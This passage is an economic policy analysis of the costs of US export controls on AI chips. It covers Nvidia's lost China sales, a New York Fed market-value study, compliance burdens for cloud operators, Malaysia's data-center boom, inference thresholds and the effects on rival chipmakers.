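| H20s Nvidia could not ship, February–April 2025 | $2.5 billion | 6% | 2.2% |
| Expected loss of H20 sales, May–July 2025 | $8.0 billion | 17% | 6.9% |
| Licensed chips sold to China, August–October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2.1% | 2.1% |

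The $4.5 billion loss was serious in 2025, but Nvidia has grown so much that it now takes in that amount every three and a half days. Nvidia reports that its revenue rose 103 percent in a year. It has now stopped shipping licensed chips to China, which would cost it about $10 billion a year at the latest quarter's rate of sales.

Nvidia's own estimate of what it could sell in China is much larger. In May 2025, Jensen Huang told investors that a $50 billion Chinese market was effectively closed to American companies. Nvidia benefits if officials believe the market is that big, and the figure assumes that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy freely.

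The licensing records suggest an even higher upper limit on lost sales. Companies applied to sell China 2.5 million chips that BIS did not approve, which would have brought in about $76 billion at $30,000 each. But Beijing was also restricting imports, which means much of that sum is not a cost of American rules.

The US government collects its 25 percent share of permitted sales as a tariff when the chips pass through the American testing laboratory, according to IST. If the tariff applies to the full price, $2.4 billion of sales would raise about $600 million. Nvidia or its customers pay this, to the benefit of American taxpayers.

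### What the stock market suggests

The best-known estimate of losses for American suppliers as a group comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines controls on sales of advanced technology to selected Chinese companies and finds that the affected American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value. Their profits and employment also fell, as did bank lending to them.

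Economists estimate a loss like this by comparing each supplier's share price after a control is announced with what the price would probably have been otherwise. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, says the researchers predicted the second price with the Fama-French five-factor model, which uses the movements of the whole market and of companies with particular characteristics, such as small size or high profits. If a supplier worth $100 billion loses 3 percent of its value when the model predicts a loss of 1 percent, the estimated effect of the control is the remaining 2 percent, or $2 billion.

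This method captures what investors expect, including sales they think the supplier will lose years later. It can also capture fears that never come true, such as Chinese retaliation. The study was last revised in February 2025, before the H20 license requirement and the November 2026 rule, so the $130 billion includes neither.

The New York Fed researchers also found that suppliers stopped selling to the restricted Chinese customers but struggled to find replacements in the United States or friendly countries. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* reaches the same conclusion but relies heavily on their work, so it adds little independent support.

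Estimates from groups close to the industry tend to emphasize research spending. ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, models in *Decoupling Risks* (2025) how American chipmakers' revenue, research and jobs would change if they lost various shares of their Chinese sales, up to a complete ban. It argues that lower revenue would lead chipmakers to spend less on research and eventually weaken their position abroad.

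That argument is plausible for a company that depends on China and has little cash. It is weaker for Nvidia, which earned $65.3 billion in profit in its latest quarter, about seven times its total operating expenses, including research. The scenarios also cover semiconductors as a whole, so their results would greatly overstate the cost of a control on AI accelerators alone.

### Complying with the November 2026 rule

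The November 2026 rule requires operators to check who owns each customer, which is hard when a customer rents through a reseller or belongs to an investment fund. Morrison Foerster advises that operators with several sites may also have to decide whether to separate the computing they do for Chinese customers from the rest. If they don't separate it, BIS might count the sites together.

Much of this work costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose an operator spends $200,000 a year on lawyers, ownership searches and license applications, and rents out all its chips full-time at $2 an hour.

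| Chips | Rental income per year | Share spent on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.75 million | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | $17.5 million | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | $175 million | 0.1% |

The $200,000 figure is an assumption, and larger operators have more customers to check. Still, a small operator would probably spend a larger share of its income on compliance.

Delays can cost an operator more than paperwork does. If 1,000 chips arrive three months late, the operator in this example loses about $4.3 million in rental income, over 20 times its yearly compliance budget. BIS can reduce such costs by answering questions quickly, but *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) says the Commerce Department has been emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

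Sellers may also go further than the rule requires. BIS can still license sales to Southeast Asia, but Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Buyers will mostly face a delay if Nvidia resumes shipping within weeks, but otherwise they will lose chips that BIS might have allowed them to buy.

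Nvidia has strong reasons to be cautious after the Megaspeed scandal. *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that its board has created a committee on national security and export controls. In *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), a Beijing research director predicted that the change would make Nvidia safer but lead to "self-imposed restrictions" and a gradual loss of its competitive edge. The interview appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in portraying American controls as self-defeating. The halt in shipments is consistent with self-imposed restrictions, but Nvidia's sales do not yet support the predicted loss of competitive edge.

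### Malaysia's data centers

Malaysia has more to lose than most countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (about $31 billion) of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the national total.

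On November 17, the day after BIS released the rule, shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Bankers had already said on November 13 that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers were on hold (Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The Megaspeed investigation and the expectation of new controls must have caused that pause, since BIS had not yet released the rule.

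An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity companies had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen", though this is one person's guess. The manager also said that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity before they had customers, with half of the capacity meant for Chinese clients. Some of those data centers might never have opened even without the controls.

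The losses will also be uneven. A property consultant in Johor, the center of Malaysia's data center boom, expects projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers to have the most trouble raising money. Data centers that already serve social media and shopping companies are at less risk. American cloud companies may gain. If Google and a Malaysian rival both want to serve a bank in Kuala Lumpur, the rival needs a license for its chips, while Google's supplier only has to file monthly reports.

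American companies have the same advantage in Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, even over local rivals with no Chinese customers. Brazil was not among the countries where Nvidia reportedly halted shipments, so a Brazilian buyer may only have to wait for a license.

### How partner governments have responded

Malaysia has mostly cooperated. Its trade minister told data centers to follow the American rules but asked Washington to clarify the license requirements and how they apply to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). After the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on November 24, the ministry had data center operators told not to host or serve any of them.

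Enforcing American policy could become a permanent expense for Malaysia. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centers and their use of powerful chips. Such a law would help BIS, which has few inspectors abroad. Malaysian taxpayers would pay for the officials who do the monitoring, though Malaysia might consider that worthwhile to keep American investment.

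Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has set a limit to this cooperation. On December 1, he told parliament that Malaysia would let the United States require American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the US, but would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). This dispute is over chips made in Malaysia, while the November rule covers chips going to its data centers. Still, it shows that American pressure on one part of the chip trade can complicate negotiations over another.

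BIS has threatened penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. These penalties could improve enforcement, but they also give governments a reason to want a supplier outside US control.

The rule's supporters in Washington have emphasized its benefits. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's best AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". If the rule is meant to stop sales to China, losing those sales is not an argument against it, but that reasoning does not cover the costs to a Brazilian university or a Malaysian cloud company.

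### Why limits on inference affect more people

Few companies train leading AI models, and those that do need thousands of chips in one place. Officials can therefore limit a control on training to very large buyers and examine each one. By contrast, hospitals, banks, schools and shops all run models, often on a few rented chips.

By the IAPS estimate for DeepSeek, 100,000 H200s can serve 800 million users a month, or about 8,000 per chip. At that rate, the 5,000 chips that could run 100,000 dangerous agents could instead serve 40 million ordinary users a month.

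If a control reduces all use of AI by the same proportion, it stops harmful and harmless uses in the ratio in which they occur. More generally:

harmless uses lost per harmful use stopped = (h × H) ÷ (d × D)

Here H and D are the numbers of harmless and dangerous uses, and h and d are the shares of each that the control stops. Suppose 100 of 10 million uses are dangerous, as in the earlier detection example, and a chip shortage cuts both kinds of use by 10 percent. The shortage stops 10 dangerous uses and about a million harmless ones. If attackers are willing to pay more than ordinary users, it might stop only one dangerous use and still stop about a million harmless ones.

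A rule can avoid most of this cost by applying only to large users, as the November rule does with its threshold of about 757 H100s. But IST's working group noted that if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, regulators might need a threshold a tenth as high to catch it. For the November rule, that would be about 75 H100s. Catching someone running Kimi K3 on sixteen chips would require an even lower threshold, which would also cover any business renting two servers.

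Lower thresholds also mean more monitoring. Cloud companies might have to compare payment details and login times across accounts to detect a customer who splits work among many of them. IST expects this to affect mainly researchers, start-ups and other lawful users, not foreign governments. Some members of its group thought a threshold could still spare almost everyone, because ordinary work uses far less computing power than training a leading model. That holds for training, but dangerous inference can use as few chips as ordinary work.

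Controls on training deprive the public of the help that the blocked models would have given, but this loss is less visible than losing access to inference. People can usually use another company's model instead, while someone who can't get inference at all can't use any model.

### Does a denied sale really cost the seller much?

When chips are scarce, a seller that can't supply one customer can supply another. The profit it loses is roughly:

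lost profit = value of denied sales × gross margin × (1 − share sold elsewhere)

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8 percent in its latest quarter. If Nvidia lost $2.4 billion in Chinese sales and found no other buyers, it would lose about $1.8 billion in gross profit. If it sold 90 percent of those chips elsewhere at the same price, it would lose about $180 million.

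Nvidia's forecasts suggest that demand is strong enough for it to sell denied chips to other buyers. On November 17, the day after BIS released the rule, the company predicted revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter. It also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70 to roughly 75 percent (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). However, Nvidia made these forecasts before the reported halt in shipments to Southeast Asia, and rapid growth does not prove that every denied chip has another buyer.

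Products made for one market are the hardest to resell. After the H20 license requirement, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, about 6 percent of the $10.5 billion in sales it had said it would lose over two quarters. American customers had little reason to want the H20 because they could buy faster chips.

The H200 falls somewhere in between. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't materially delay American orders, which would be unnecessary if chips were plentiful. But according to IST, American data centers were already retiring H200s that month. So Nvidia may find another buyer more easily for a new Vera Rubin chip, or for the factory capacity to make one, than for an H200 already in a warehouse.

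The New York Fed's researchers, who studied many companies and products, found that suppliers struggled to replace Chinese customers. This may be because few of those suppliers had as many buyers waiting as Nvidia did.

Scarcity also reduces the total loss to users worldwide. If a server intended for Johor goes to Texas instead, an American customer gains the computing power that the Malaysian customer loses. But the owner of a half-empty data center in Johor still has to repay its lenders.

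### Do controls help rival chipmakers?

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips may buy Huawei's instead. That gives Huawei money for research and encourages programmers to write software for its chips. If Huawei's chips become good enough, Nvidia may lose those customers permanently, and future American controls will have less effect on them.

The New York Fed's research supports part of this argument. Chinese companies subject to controls formed new relationships with local suppliers and bought more from foreign suppliers that the controls did not affect. Russia has similarly found new suppliers since 2022, though it pays some of them far more than other buyers do.

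China was trying to replace American chips before the AI controls began, under a national semiconductor policy that the Congressional Research Service dates to 2014. IST concludes that allowing H200 sales has not visibly changed this effort. Beijing reportedly made some import approvals conditional on companies also buying Chinese chips, in a 70:30 ratio. Therefore, only the additional growth that the controls cause at Huawei and its competitors counts as a cost, and nobody can observe how fast those companies would have grown without the controls.

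In 2025 and 2026, Beijing held back purchases of both the H20 and the H200 after Washington allowed them, which suggests that ending the controls would not bring back the whole Chinese market. The controls may still have contributed to the lost sales, because Beijing might have felt less need to protect its chipmakers if it had never lost access to Nvidia's best products.

Retaliation can also shift the cost to industries unrelated to AI. China has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which many manufacturers need. In July 2025, BIS dropped license requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing the magnets for American companies. In effect, the US government gave up one technology control to relieve a shortage elsewhere in the economy.

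### What a fair estimate would need

A cost-benefit estimate should compare the harm that a control prevents with all four costs:

net benefit = harm prevented − lost profits − compliance costs − harmless use lost − strategic costs

Adding up the published figures would give the wrong total. A fall in a company's market value already includes the profits investors expect it to lose, so counting both would count the same loss twice. Lost revenue overstates a company's loss because a company that makes fewer chips also spends less making them. Sales that move from one company to another and tariffs should not count as losses to the world, though they matter to whoever loses the sale or pays the tariff.

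Only companies know several of the most useful numbers. Nvidia could say how many chips it has held back from Southeast Asia and how many it has sold elsewhere. Data center operators could report what they spend on checking customers and how many harmless ones they have turned away. Without those figures, the $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled cloud business that SemiAnalysis counted can't be divided into permanent losses, sales that moved to other data centers, and postponed deals.

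The benefit is even harder to estimate. In the rule's introduction, BIS does not say how much the rule would reduce the dangers it lists. If a control costs $1 billion a year and a typical ransomware attack does $10 million of damage, the control has to prevent 100 attacks a year to break even. It would also break even if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points.

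The November rule could hardly prevent 100 ransomware attacks a year, because these attacks need far fewer chips than the rule's threshold allows. It could more plausibly slow a large military or intelligence operation or make it more expensive, but no public data show how likely such an operation is or how long the rule would delay it.
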